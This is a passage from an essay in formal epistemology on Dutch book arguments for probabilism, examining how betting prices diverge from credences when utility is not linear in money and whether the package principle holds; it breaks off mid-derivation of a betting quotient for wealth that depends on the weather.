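# Self-ratifying decisions and what bets can show when utility is not linear in money

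## What is a Dutch book argument, and what does it assume?

Betting arguments infer what a rational person must believe, or how she must choose, from the bets she would accept. The best known is the Dutch book argument, which concludes that a person's degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. If they do not, someone can offer her a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that are each acceptable given her beliefs but together lose her money whatever happens. Philosophers have since applied similar arguments to how beliefs should change over time, disputes between theories of rational choice, and puzzles about memory loss. Most of these arguments assume that an extra dollar is worth the same to the bettor however many dollars she has, and that taking a bet does not alter her chance of winning it. Both assumptions can fail, and much of the interest of the subject is in how much of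 the arguments still holds without them.

Nobody is sure where the name comes from. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek mentions speculation that it refers to the shrewdness of seventeenth-century Dutch merchants, and notes that the phrase was in print by 1955, when the logician R. Sherman Lehman attributed it to bookmakers.

### Credences, utilities and bets

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain tomorrow is a little more confident that it will rain than that it will not. Probabilism is the thesis that rational credences satisfy the three axioms of probability. The first is that no credence is below 0. The second is that a tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", has credence 1. The third is that if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences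 in each.

Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. Skyrms's *Coherence* describes a way to set these numbers that comes from Frank Ramsey and, later, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The worst outcome under consideration gets utility 0 and the best gets utility 1. Any other outcome has utility *x* if the person is indifferent between it and a gamble with a known chance *x* of the best outcome and the worst otherwise. Utility is linear in money when each extra dollar adds the same amount of utility. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the person's credence that the act will lead to it.

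A bet with price C and stake S pays S if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise, so the buyer either gains S − C or loses C. Its betting quotient is C/S, the price per dollar of stake. If a buyer has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, and her utility is linear in dollars, then her expected gain from a $1 bet on rain at $0.60 is 0.6 × $0.40 − 0.4 × $0.60 = $0. She would as readily sell this bet as buy it, so $0.60 is her fair price.

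Conversely, one can use the price to measure the credence. Gillies's *The subjective theory* describes a procedure in which a psychologist asks a man to name his betting quotient on some event, and picks the stake only afterwards. She may choose a negative stake, which makes him the seller of the bet instead of the buyer. If he knew he would be buying, he should name a low quotient, and if he knew he would be selling, a high one. Since he doesn't know which he will be doing, he has to rely on what he really thinks. The stake must be small relative to his wealth but large enough that he takes the question seriously.

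### A sure loss of twenty cents

Suppose a woman has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. Her credences add up to 1.2, which the axioms forbid. Suppose too that she considers $0.60 a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and the same for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookie sells her both bets. She pays $1.20 and gets $1.00 back, because exactly one of the bets wins.

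| | Bet on rain | Bet on no rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | −$0.20 |
| It does not rain | −$0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.20 |

The bookie doesn't need to know anything about the weather. If her credences had been 0.4 and 0.4, he would have bought both bets from her for $0.80 and collected a dollar, with the same result for her. A sure loss like this one occurs in every possible case, whereas an expected loss is a negative average over cases that may include gains.

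### The theorem and its converse

The example is one instance of the Dutch book theorem, which says that if a person's betting quotients violate the axioms of probability, there is a set of bets at those quotients that guarantees her a net loss. The proof takes the axioms one at a time. Someone who prices a $1 bet at minus ten cents will pay ten cents to have someone else take the bet from her, and she cannot get anything back. Someone who prices a $1 bet on a tautology at ninety cents will sell it at that price and must then pay out a dollar. If her price is above a dollar, the bookie sells her the bet, and she gets back only a dollar.

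Skyrms illustrates the addition axiom with a horse race in which the bookie is the victim. The bookie values a contract that pays a pound of gold if Stewball wins at one ounce, and the same contract on Molly at one ounce, but he puts a value of four ounces on a contract that pays a pound if either horse wins. A customer buys the two separate contracts for two ounces, sells the bookie the either-horse contract for four, and keeps the difference. If either horse wins, the customer collects a pound on one of the contracts he bought and owes a pound on the one he sold. If the bookie had valued the either-horse contract at less than the two separate contracts combined, the customer would have made the opposite trades.

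The theorem alone gives nobody a reason to obey the axioms, because people who obey them might be open to sure losses as well. As Hájek points out, the argument also needs the converse Dutch book theorem, which John Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955. By this theorem, if a person's betting quotients obey the axioms, no set of bets at those quotients guarantees her a loss. This is because every bet at such quotients has an expected gain of zero, so any finite collection of them does too, and a total that was negative in every possible case could not average out at zero.

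Both results depend on which losses count as sure and which bets are allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a person who bets that something is red and green all over. She cannot win, but she satisfies the axioms in their usual form, which covers only the truths of logic. Kemeny and Lehman also allowed only finitely many bets. Nobody disputes the mathematics within such limits.

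The bets so far are all offered at the same time. In a diachronic Dutch book, or Dutch strategy, a bookie offers bets at different times. The bettor finds each bet acceptable when it is offered, but together they lose her money whatever happens. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds that the plan for placing the bets must be available at the outset, so Tuesday's bet may depend on Monday's news, but the plan must cover every case in advance.

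### What Ramsey and de Finetti claimed

Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it was not published until 1931, after his death. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently worked out the same idea at about the same time and published it first, in 1930. Gillies therefore calls the result the Ramsey–De Finetti theorem: betting quotients are coherent, meaning that nobody can make a Dutch book against them, if and only if they satisfy the axioms of probability.

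De Finetti identified a person's credence with her betting quotient, which made the Dutch book theorem the foundation of probability. On his view, personal probabilities are the prices a person sets for bets, and coherence makes them obey the mathematical laws. In his early papers, the stakes were small sums of money. Ramsey held that the degree of a belief is roughly how far we are prepared to act on it. He treated betting as one kind of action among others, and he wanted the stakes in utility.

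Ramsey objected that if someone's credences break the laws of probability, "his choice would depend on the precise form" in which the options were offered to him. He mentioned the Dutch book, in which a cunning bettor could then take that person's money, only as an afterthought. Skyrms reads the cunning bettor as a dramatic device and the loss as a symptom of a deeper inconsistency. The horse race supports this reading. The two separate contracts together pay exactly what the either-horse contract pays. Even if no one bets with him, the bookie is inconsistent in valuing the same payoffs at two ounces under one description and four under another.

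### From the theorem to a verdict on beliefs

The theorem is about prices. To get from it to a conclusion about what people ought to believe, the argument needs four further premises:

1. Credence fixes the fair price: for someone with credence *p* in a proposition, the fair price of a bet on it with stake S is *p*S.
2. Bets that are acceptable singly are acceptable together, because the value of several bets taken together is the sum of their separate values. This is the package principle.
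3. Accepting a bet leaves the probability of the event unchanged.
4. A sure loss reveals a fault of reason.

The fair-price premise and the package principle both depend on utility being linear in money. If a bettor feels a loss of sixty cents more keenly, dollar for dollar, than a gain of forty, a credence of 0.6 no longer makes $0.60 her fair price for a bet that pays $1. Two bets can also be worth less together than the sum of their separate values, as when losing both would leave the bettor without bus fare home. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, assumes that the bettor is neutral about risk and that her utility is linear in some quantity, which he calls money for convenience, and he grants that neither assumption is realistic.

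The fair-price premise faces another difficulty even when utility is linear. The calculation that made $0.60 a fair price used a credence of 0.4 in no rain, but the woman in the example has a credence of 0.6. With her actual credences, her expected gain from the bet on rain is 0.6 × $0.40 − 0.6 × $0.60, or minus twelve cents, so she will turn it down. The most she would pay for either bet is fifty cents. At that price, the two bets together cost a dollar and return a dollar, so there is no Dutch book. The philosopher Brian Hedden raised this objection in 2013, arguing that a person should maximise expected utility even when her credences are incoherent, and that those credences then need not commit her to the bets in the book. Equating credence with fair price already assumes that her credences in a proposition and its negation sum to 1, which is part of what the argument was meant to prove.

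Pettigrew concedes to Hedden that the fair-price rule can look foolish, since it would require someone with credence 0.99 in a proposition and 0.99 in its negation to pay £98 for a bet that pays £100. But expected utility also gives incoherent people strange advice. Suppose two people both have credence 0 in no rain, while one has credence 0.01 in rain and the other 0.99. Both maximise expected utility by paying anything up to the full stake for a bet on rain, although the first hardly believes it will rain. Pettigrew responds by weakening the premise to say that a person *may* pay the price that matches her credence, and holds that credences are at fault if they merely permit a sure loss. This rescues the example of the two sixty-cent bets, but makes the argument depend more on the premise about sure losses.

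Writers seldom state separately the premise that placing a bet does not affect the event bet on. Hájek treats violations of it as exceptions to the fair-price premise, since credence and betting price can differ when the bettor sees a correlation between the proposition and the bet's price, its stake or the fact that she has placed it. Skyrms makes the premise true by definition. He defines bets as functions that assign a payoff to each possible state of the world, and a function cannot influence anything. But placing a real bet can affect the outcome, as when a woman bets a thousand dollars that she will finish a marathon and so gains a reason to keep running. Whether such a bet is worth taking can depend on whether she takes it. The premise therefore raises the question of self-ratification, which is whether an option is at least as good as every alternative on the supposition that one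 chooses it.

The remaining step, from a sure loss to a fault of reason, is doubtful if one takes the loss literally. Incoherent credences lose the bettor no money until somebody offers the right bets, and she can decline them. The same prices also expose her to a sure gain. If the bookie bought the two bets on the weather from her, she would take in $1.20 and pay out $1.00. Hájek gives the name "Czech book" to the parallel argument that one ought to break the axioms because doing so makes a sure gain possible. He answers it by having the bettor accept favourable bets as well as fair ones, so that a coherent bettor also takes sure gains when someone offers them. A sure loss is also not the worst thing that can happen to a bettor. Hájek would rather lose a penny for certain than run a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. Some sure losses involve no fault of reason. A person who knows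 no chemistry may reasonably have some credence that water is not H₂O, even though a bet on it cannot win.

Ramsey's version of the premise is better because it places the fault in the bettor's valuations, whether or not she ever loses money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts roughly this form of the argument, concluding that incoherence is a defect in a person's system of evaluation, given idealised assumptions about how credences guide the valuation of bets. But a system of evaluation contains preferences as well as beliefs, and the Dutch book alone does not show that the beliefs are at fault.

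## Does the argument need utility to be linear in money?

A sure loss is bad for anyone who would rather have more money than less. The woman who lost twenty cents on the weather would rather have kept it, whether twenty cents is a lot to her or hardly anything. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adds that someone who doesn't prefer more money does nothing irrational by giving it away, and that this sort of argument doesn't need money. An exploiter could take anything else the victim cares about.

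In his opening example, an academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, but he also prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. A dean lets him swap contracts for $20 each time. After three swaps, the academic has the contract he began with and is $60 poorer. The example requires each swap to be worth $20 to him when he makes it, but losing the third $20 may well matter more to him than losing the first.

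People with coherent credences can also avoid a sure loss without having linear utility. Suppose a woman has coherent credences, maximises expected utility, and judges each offer in view of the bets she already holds. Every bet she accepts leaves her expected utility at least as high as it was. A finite series of bets that made her poorer in every possible case would lower her expected utility, so she would never accept the whole series. This holds however much or little each extra dollar matters to her, as long as it matters somewhat.

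The problem is in the other direction. To show by a Dutch book argument that someone is incoherent, we infer her credences from her betting prices, or her prices from her credences, and then add up the prices. Both steps can fail when her utility is not linear in money.

### One coin and several prices

A woman has $100 and can buy or sell a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. Her credence in heads is 0.5. If her utility were linear in money, she would buy the bet for up to $50 and sell it for $50 or more.

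Now suppose that her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. Going from $50 to $100 is then worth as much to her as going from $100 to $200, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. If she buys the bet at price *x*, she will have 200 − *x* after heads and 100 − *x* after tails. The most she will pay is the price that leaves her expected utility where it was:

½ log(200 − *x*) + ½ log(100 − *x*) = log 100

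The solution is $38.20. If she sells the bet at price *y*, she will have *y* after heads, when she has to pay out, and 100 + *y* after tails. Setting ½ log *y* + ½ log(100 + *y*) equal to log 100 gives *y* = $61.80. At prices between $38.20 and $61.80 she will neither buy nor sell, although her credence is 0.5.

The price at which she is equally reluctant to buy and to sell does not generally match her credence. Here that price is $50, which matches her credence only because the coin is fair. If her credence in heads were 0.6, the price would be about $58, not $60.

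If her utility is instead her wealth squared, each extra dollar adds more utility than the last, so she likes risk. She would pay up to $63.40 for the bet on heads alone and, by symmetry, the same for a bet on tails alone. The table shows what happens if she buys the bet on heads for $63.40 and a bookie then offers her a $100 bet on tails.

| Utility | Most she pays for heads | Least she sells heads for | Most she then pays for tails |
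|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in wealth | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Logarithm of wealth | $38.20 | $61.80 | $61.80 |
| Wealth squared | $63.40 | $36.60 | $36.60 |

In each row, the price of heads and the later price of tails add up to $100. They must, because the two bets together pay $100 for certain, which is worth $100 to anyone who prefers more money.

A psychologist who took the risk-lover's betting quotients for her credences would record 0.634 for both heads and tails and declare her incoherent. By the Dutch book theorem, there is a book at those quotients, in which a bookie sells her both bets for $126.80 and pays her $100 however the coin lands. But she won't buy both. If she buys the heads bet for $63.40, she will end up with either $136.60 or $36.60, a gamble she likes as much as the $100 she started with. Adding a bet on tails at price *y* would swap that gamble for a certain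 136.60 − *y*, so she will pay no more than $36.60 for it. The bookie also can't sell her the heads bet for $63.40 and buy it straight back for $36.60, because that is her selling price only when she holds just cash. Once she owns the bet, she won't sell it for less than $63.40.

Her credences are coherent and she is safe from Dutch books, but her prices for bets considered one at a time violate the laws of probability. So those prices don't prove that her beliefs are at fault.

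One could respond by loosening the link and saying that credence is only one of several things that fix a person's prices, but a sure loss might then come from one of the others. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) generalises the point, arguing that any link between credences and betting strong enough to make a sure loss count against the credences is too strong to be a believable account of how people ought to bet.

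### When incoherent credences escape

Curved utility can also hide incoherence. Return to the woman whose credence is 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and give her $100 and logarithmic utility. As in the fair-price premise, let her value each bet by weighting a win by her credence *p* and a loss by 1 − *p*. (Hedden would object to this weighting, but with linear utility it is what makes the Dutch book work.) For a bet with a $100 stake, her highest price solves

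0.6 log(200 − *x*) + 0.4 log(100 − *x*) = log 100

and comes to about $47.11. If a bookie sells her both bets at that price, she pays about $94 and gets back $100. He can't profit by buying from her either, since she will not sell either bet for less than about $70. At these prices there is no sure loss, although her credences add up to 1.2.

When the stake is $1, her price for each bet is about 59.9 cents. The two bets together cost her about $1.20 and return $1, so she again loses about twenty cents. Gaining or losing a dollar hardly changes what money is worth to someone who has $100, which is why de Finetti wanted small stakes.

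At the larger stake, she escapes a sure loss only if she prices both bets before she holds either. Suppose she buys the rain bet for $47.11 and the bookie then offers her the other. She now has $152.89 if it rains and $52.89 if it doesn't. The bet on no rain would remove this risk, so it is worth more to her than it was at the start. With the same weight of 0.6 on no rain, she will pay up to about $72 for it. If she pays that, she will have spent about $119 on the pair and is sure to lose about $19.

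If the bookie offers the bets as a single package, she will refuse to pay more than $100 for it, because she only needs to notice that it pays $100 whatever the weather. Pruss (2014) describes a general rule for valuing a whole portfolio in this way. The rule groups the possibilities by the portfolio's total payoff, multiplies each total by the person's credence that the portfolio will pay it, and adds the results. Someone who follows this rule can have inconsistent credences and still turn down some Dutch books, though Pruss warns that other inconsistent credences remain exploitable.

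The woman makes a sure gain, suffers a sure loss or declines to trade depending on how she groups the two bets when she values them, even though her credences, her utility and the bets stay the same. The Dutch book argument therefore needs a premise about the grouping.

### The package principle

That premise is the package principle, that the prices of separate bets add up. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states it separately from the fair-price premise, and applying it repeatedly gives the price of any finite book. If a person's credences in several propositions are *c*₁, *c*₂, … and the stakes on them are *S*₁, *S*₂, …, she ought to pay *c*₁*S*₁ + *c*₂*S*₂ + … for all the bets together.

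In the case for the probability axioms, only the addition axiom, also called additivity, depends on the package principle. The book against someone with credence 0.9 in a tautology needs only one bet, and her loss follows for any utility that rises with money. Suppose a bookie paid her a full dollar for a $1 bet on the tautology. She would expect to end up either where she began or a dollar better off, so she must be willing to accept a little less, which guarantees her a loss. A negative credence also leads to a loss on a single bet.

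Henry Kyburg objected in 1978 that the argument has no right to the principle, and Frederic Schick made the objection prominent in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986). Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, shows exactly where the gap is. Let *p* and *q* be incompatible, and let V stand for the value a person puts on a bet. The argument needs both of these equalities:

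V(bet on *p*) + V(bet on *q*) = V(both bets together) = V(bet on *p* or *q*)

The equality on the right is hard to deny. Two equal bets on *p* and on *q* pay the same in every case as one such bet on "*p* or *q*", so anyone who values them differently values the same thing in two ways. The equality on the left is the package principle, and consistency does not require it, because the value of two goods together need not be the sum of their separate values. A person can reject the left-hand equality and turn down the book while always valuing the pair exactly as she values the bet on "*p* or *q*".

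In Armendt's example, a man has $2. The bus home costs $1, but he would rather take a cab, which costs $6. He is willing to risk $1 to win $6 if a fair die lands on six, because if he loses he can still take the bus. He would also accept the same bet on a five, but he won't accept both bets together, since he would then have a two-in-three chance of losing both dollars and having to walk. In dollars alone, each bet has an expected gain of about seventeen cents, and the pair has twice that. He turns down the pair because losing his last dollar would be much worse for him than losing the first.

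Strictly speaking, Armendt's argument isn't affected if people revise their prices after placing a bet, because it concerns the credences and valuations that a person has at a single time. The critic therefore needs a case where the principle fails at a single time. The man with the bus fare and the bettors with the coin are both such cases. Before making any bet, the risk-lover values heads at $63.40, tails at $63.40 and the pair at $100.

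Schick raised the same objection to money pumps. The academic with the three contracts finds each swap worth $20 when he considers it alone, but it doesn't follow that he should find all three together worth $60.

The principle can fail for reasons other than the worth of money. Hájek imagines being confident both that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates it when he bets on politics, so placing the bet on Labour lowers his confidence in her mood. The value of the two bets together differs from the sum of their separate values, because placing one is evidence about whether he will win the other. Hájek points out that excluding such cases, by allowing only books whose bets don't interfere with one another, would make the Dutch book theorem false, because a person's only incoherent credences might concern propositions where the bets do interfere.

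The problem is worse for infinite packages. Hájek retells a story by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many she is expelled from the Garden. Each extra piece makes her better off, whichever others she takes, but taking them all leaves her much worse off. Hájek therefore thinks the principle is especially doubtful in arguments that extend the addition axiom to infinitely many propositions.

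### Divided-mind inconsistency

Skyrms and Armendt reply that the betting is meant to dramatise a fault in the bettor's valuations, and that critics who attack the betting have missed this purpose. A person has this fault, which Armendt calls divided-mind inconsistency, when she gives "two different choice-guiding evaluations to the same thing" at the same time. Another bettor can exploit it by selling her something at the higher of her two values and buying it back at the lower. The inconsistency would be a flaw even if it were profitable. It might be sensible for her to accept rich rewards for being inconsistent, but Armendt would say only that a rational choice had led to an irrational belief.

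This answers several objections from the last section, such as that bookies are rare or that one can refuse to bet, but it doesn't answer Schick's. Someone who violates additivity has a divided mind only if she gives the same thing two values. She has valued three different bets, one on *p*, one on *q*, and one on "*p* or *q*". Her values show a divided mind only if valuing the separate bets as she does commits her to valuing the pair at their sum, which is the package principle again. The risk-lover values the pair at $100 under every description, so her mind isn't divided.

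The horse race seemed to show the inconsistency directly, but the bookie never priced the two separate contracts as a pair. He priced each at an ounce of gold, and the either-horse contract at four. He is inconsistent given Skyrms's stipulations that he is very rich and will trade these contracts in any quantity at the stated prices, along with the assumption, made for the time being, that an ounce of gold counts the same whether it comes on top of big winnings or big losses. Without these stipulations, he could value each contract at one ounce and the pair at four, as someone might if they had little use for one horse's chance of winning but a pressing need for the better odds of the two.

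Other writers have noticed this dependence. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* derives a contradiction between sure loss and fair prices only "given a plausible additivity assumption". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Armendt that treating joint bets on *p* and on *q* as the same option as a bet on "*p* or *q*" presumes that values are additive, which goes beyond having credences in the three propositions. It also raises doubts about whether every violation of the other axioms involves valuing the same option in two different ways. A person who has never heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be less than certain of it without valuing anything in two ways.

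Armendt acknowledges the gap but argues that it is small. He first lets the bets pay in rough quantities of value instead of dollars, which removes the problem of the bus fare. The natural reason for still rejecting the package principle is that compounded losses matter more to the bettor than their sum. In that case, he says, she should have objected earlier, to the assumption that her betting quotient stays the same when the stakes grow. If she will risk one unit of value to win six on a five, that assumption has her risk two to win twelve, and a doubled loss on one proposition should trouble her as much as two losses on different ones. Armendt traces the assumption to the view that what we believe does not depend on how much is at stake. He therefore thinks that someone who rejects it is rejecting the whole Bayesian picture of belief, not exposing a fallacy in the Dutch book argument.

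The argument is weaker when the bets pay in money, because a person's prices can change with the stake while her belief stays the same. The woman with logarithmic utility has credence 0.5 in heads whether the stake is $1 or $100, but her highest betting quotient falls from about 0.499 to 0.382. She can agree with everything Armendt holds about belief and still reject the package principle for dollars. The reply therefore depends on his first move, from dollars to value, which assumes that there are quantities of value in which to pay out bets. Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, credits Schick with questioning this assumption. The defence, which Pettigrew labels "No Commodity", is that there may be nothing to bet with in which the bettor's utility is linear.

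Armendt also admits that his argument covers only half of the ways the principle can fail. It explains why a pair of bets might be worth less than the sum of its parts, as with the bus fare, but not why a pair might be worth more. He thinks cases of the second kind are harder to find, and mentions only someone who overpays for one broad insurance policy compared with what she would pay for two narrow ones. But they are not hard to find, at least where money is concerned. The woman with logarithmic utility would pay $38.20 for each bet on the coin and $100 for both. The same thing can happen when the pair isn't certain to pay out. With the same $100, she would pay $11.87 for a $100 bet on rolling a five, the same for a bet on a six, and $24.51 for a bet on either, which is 77 cents more than she would pay for the two separate bets.

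Such people can miss a sure gain by valuing their bets singly, but that is different from the sure loss in the Dutch book argument. If someone offered the woman both bets on the coin at $40 each, she would refuse each on its own and so pass up a certain $20. Pettigrew describes similar offers on a tennis match, where one bet pays £3 if Paolini wins, the other pays £3 if she loses, and each costs £1. Someone who declines both ends up £1 worse off than if they had accepted both, whoever wins. The woman can avoid the mistake by considering the two offers together, without changing her credences.

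Armendt falls back on treating the Dutch book as an illustration whose assumptions hold often enough to be useful. This is a fair defence of using it to explain what incoherence is like. To prove that credences must be additive, though, the argument still needs a reason why the values of separate bets should add up.

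## What can replace linear utility, and what gap remains?

The values of separate bets add up if the bettor's utility is linear in whatever the bets pay. Most repairs to the Dutch book argument therefore replace money with another form of payment, or keep the sums so small that the curvature of her utility hardly matters. A few infer credence from something other than betting prices, or reach a weaker conclusion.

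### Small stakes

De Finetti's small stakes help because a short stretch of a smooth utility curve is nearly straight. For the woman with $100 and logarithmic utility, the highest betting quotient she will accept on an event is below her credence *p* by roughly *p*(1 − *p*)*S*/200, where *S* is the stake in dollars.

Since the error shrinks with the stake, a bookie can always make the stake small enough to expose her incoherence, but his profit will be small. If her credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.001, and she prices both bets before she holds either, he makes a sure profit only at stakes below about 40 cents, and the most he can make is a hundredth of a cent. The small profit is not a problem for anyone who, like Skyrms, treats the loss as a symptom of incoherence.

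The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that someone whose utility curve bends sharply even over small sums would have to be absurdly cautious about larger ones. His argument applies to a person who, at any level of wealth, would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If her utility curve explains the refusal, gaining $110 would add less utility than losing $100 would take away. A dollar at the top of that $210 range is then worth at most ten elevenths as much to her as a dollar at the bottom. Since she would refuse the bet at any level of wealth, the value of a dollar to her falls by at least an eleventh with every further $210. Rabin calculated that she would therefore turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount.

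Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch books*, cite Rabin's result as a reason to treat utility as linear when stakes are small. But the result also makes it harder to rely on small stakes, because many people turn down bets like the first one. If the curve of their utility can't be the reason, something else is lowering their prices, and reducing the stakes may not remove it.

### Paying in utility, or in lottery tickets

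Ramsey wanted the stakes measured in utility from the start. For the woman with logarithmic utility, each doubling of her wealth adds the same amount of utility, so let one doubling be the unit. With credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, she gives up 0.6 units for each of two bets, one on rain and one on no rain, that return one unit if they win. She loses 0.2 units whatever the weather, which takes her from $100 to about $87, so the bets reveal her incoherence even though her utility is not linear in money.

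The values of the bets now add up, but only because the bookie adjusts the dollar payments. Losing 0.6 units of utility costs her about $34 if she has $100, and about $45 if she has just won the other bet. He can't say what a bet pays until he knows her utility curve and everything else she will have in each case. She must also already value gambles by their expected utility, because he relied on that to find the curve. And if her utility scale runs from a worst outcome to a best one, he can't offer the "stakes of any size" that Armendt includes in his idealised betting scenario.

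In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith proposed a payment that works without knowledge of the curve. The bets pay in lottery tickets for a single fixed prize. Suppose there are 1,000 tickets and one of them wins $500. The expected utility of holding *n* tickets is

*u*(no prize) + (*n*/1000) × [*u*(prize) − *u*(no prize)]

The amount in square brackets is the same however many tickets she has, so each ticket adds the same expected utility, whatever her utility for money. Suppose she starts with 200 tickets and trades 60 for a bet that returns 100 if it rains, and another 60 for a bet that returns 100 if it doesn't. She ends up with 180 tickets whether or not it rains, so her chance of the prize falls from 20% to 18%.

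This assumes that the draw has nothing to do with the weather, that she values chances of the prize in proportion to their size, and that the prize is worth as much to her if it rains as if it doesn't. The second assumption fails if she would give much more to go from a 99% chance to certainty than from 50% to 51%, because then she doesn't value every ticket equally.

### Deriving credence and utility together

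We can also avoid assuming a utility curve by deriving it, along with the bettor's credences, from her preferences. A representation theorem states that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility with coherent credences.

Ramsey's method begins with a proposition that the person doesn't care about in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose she is indifferent between a gamble that leaves her with $200 on heads and $50 on tails and one that leaves her with $50 on heads and $200 on tails. Since she prefers $200 to $50, her credence in heads must be one half, whatever the shape of her utility curve. Suppose she is also indifferent between either gamble and $100 for certain. Then $100 lies halfway between $50 and $200 in utility. If she is also indifferent between $100 for certain and a gamble that leaves her with $200 if it rains and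 $50 if it doesn't, her credence in rain is one half. In money, she is risking $50 to win $100, a betting quotient of one third, so a psychologist who assumed linear utility would underestimate her credence.

Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), began by comparing the probabilities of events. On his approach, a person thinks rain more probable than snow if she would rather bet on rain than on snow for the same prize, and this preference must hold for every prize. He then obtained numerical probabilities by dividing the possibilities into ever finer sets of equally probable events.

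Conditions on preferences replace the package principle. An important one is Savage's sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same result when it doesn't rain, a person's preference between them shouldn't depend on what that result is. *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs Through Betting Consistency* gives a more recent version of the approach, which starts by requiring bets to be consistent with one another. In one form, adding the full sure-thing principle gives ordinary expected utility, while adding a restricted version gives a theory in which beliefs need not be additive. So someone who doubts that credences must be additive can likewise doubt the full sure-thing principle.

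*Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) points out that if a representation theorem establishes that rational people have coherent credences, it replaces the Dutch book argument. Hedden doesn't find the representation theorem argument convincing, however.

### Adding only bets that rank outcomes alike

Diecidue and Wakker keep utility linear by measuring outcomes in units of utility, and change the rule for combining bets. They define a book as a set of preferences held at a single time, so nobody has to make offers in sequence. The person is content to make each swap of one gamble for another, but all the swaps together leave her worse off in every case. If her preferences are complete and transitive and every gamble has a fair price, she avoids books exactly when she maximises expected value for some assignment of probabilities. They see the requirement to avoid books as essentially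 additivity, which means that receiving a further gamble doesn't change her preference between two others.

Additivity is questionable when one gamble protects against another. In one example, a person prefers a certain $9 to a bet that pays $20 if a coin lands heads, and also to a bet that pays $20 if the same toss lands tails. Together these preferences make a Dutch book, because she gives up a certain $20 for $18. But either bet alone might pay nothing, while holding both guarantees $20.

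Diecidue and Wakker therefore suggest adding up gambles only if they are comonotonic, meaning that no two of them rank a pair of possible cases in opposite ways. A $20 bet on heads and a $10 bet on heads are comonotonic, but a bet on heads and a bet on tails aren't. If a person avoids all comonotonic books, her preferences fit a set of weights for events, called a capacity. The certain event has weight 1, the impossible event has weight 0, and an event never has less weight than one it includes. The weights of an event and its complement need not sum to 1. If heads and tails each have weight 0.4, a $20 bet on either is worth $8, but the two bets together are worth $20 because they pay $20 however the coin lands.

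This repair gives up much of the conclusion. A bet on rain pays more if it rains, and a bet on no rain pays more if it doesn't, so the restricted principle doesn't let us add them, and weights of 0.6 and 0.6 are allowed. It also allows preferences that Diecidue and Wakker themselves consider irrational, such as those of a roulette player who will put $1 on any of 37 numbers for a net win of $35. If he bets on all of them, he loses a dollar for certain. They regard the weaker principle mainly as a description of how people behave, not of how they should.

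### Fair odds without betting

*Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (Christensen 1996) ties credences to judgments about which odds are fair, not to a willingness to bet. A credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair, other things being equal. Someone with credence two thirds in a proposition may decline to put up $200 against a bookmaker's $100 because she is averse to risk, or because the $200 is worth more than twice the $100 to her. Her belief still justifies evaluating those odds as fair. Christensen holds that her beliefs are themselves defective if they sanction each of a set of odds that together guarantee a loss, and someone can see this without any knowledge of the world.

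Christensen argues that the fault can't be in the preferences, because people with no preferences could still have flawed beliefs. If such people were more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow, their beliefs would be flawed, and it would be strained to trace the flaw to the bets they would make if they came to want things.

The curve of the bettor's utility is then one of the "other things" that Christensen holds equal. The argument still assumes that if bets at several fair odds together guarantee a loss, this counts against the beliefs behind those odds. That is easier to accept when the beliefs determine which odds are fair than when they determine what the bettor is willing to pay. Christensen doesn't claim the argument is conclusive, and acknowledges the objection that the link between credences and fair odds comes from expected utility theory, which presupposes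 coherent credences. Christensen replies that a person can see the link without knowing any laws of probability. This is plausible for someone whose credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, but harder to accept for someone with credence 0.99 in both.

### Wealth that depends on the weather

Even when the stakes are tiny and the credences coherent, a price can fail to match a credence because of what the bettor already has. Take a street trader who will have *w*₁ if it rains and *w*₂ if it doesn't, apart from any bet. Her credence in rain is *p*, and she buys a bet on it with a very small stake at betting quotient *q*. Write *u*′(*w*) for the utility that an extra dollar adds at wealth *w*. For each dollar staked, she gains 1 − *q* if it rains, worth *u*′(*w*₁)(1 − *q*) to her, and loses *q* if it doesn't, which costs her *u*′(*w*₂)*q*. The price is fair when the expected gain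 equals the expected loss:

*p* · *u*′(*w*₁) · (1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) · *u*′(*w*₂) · *q*

Solving for *q* gives

*q* = *p* · *u*′(*w*₁) / [*p* · *u*′(*w*₁) + (1 − *p*) · *u*′(*w*₂)]

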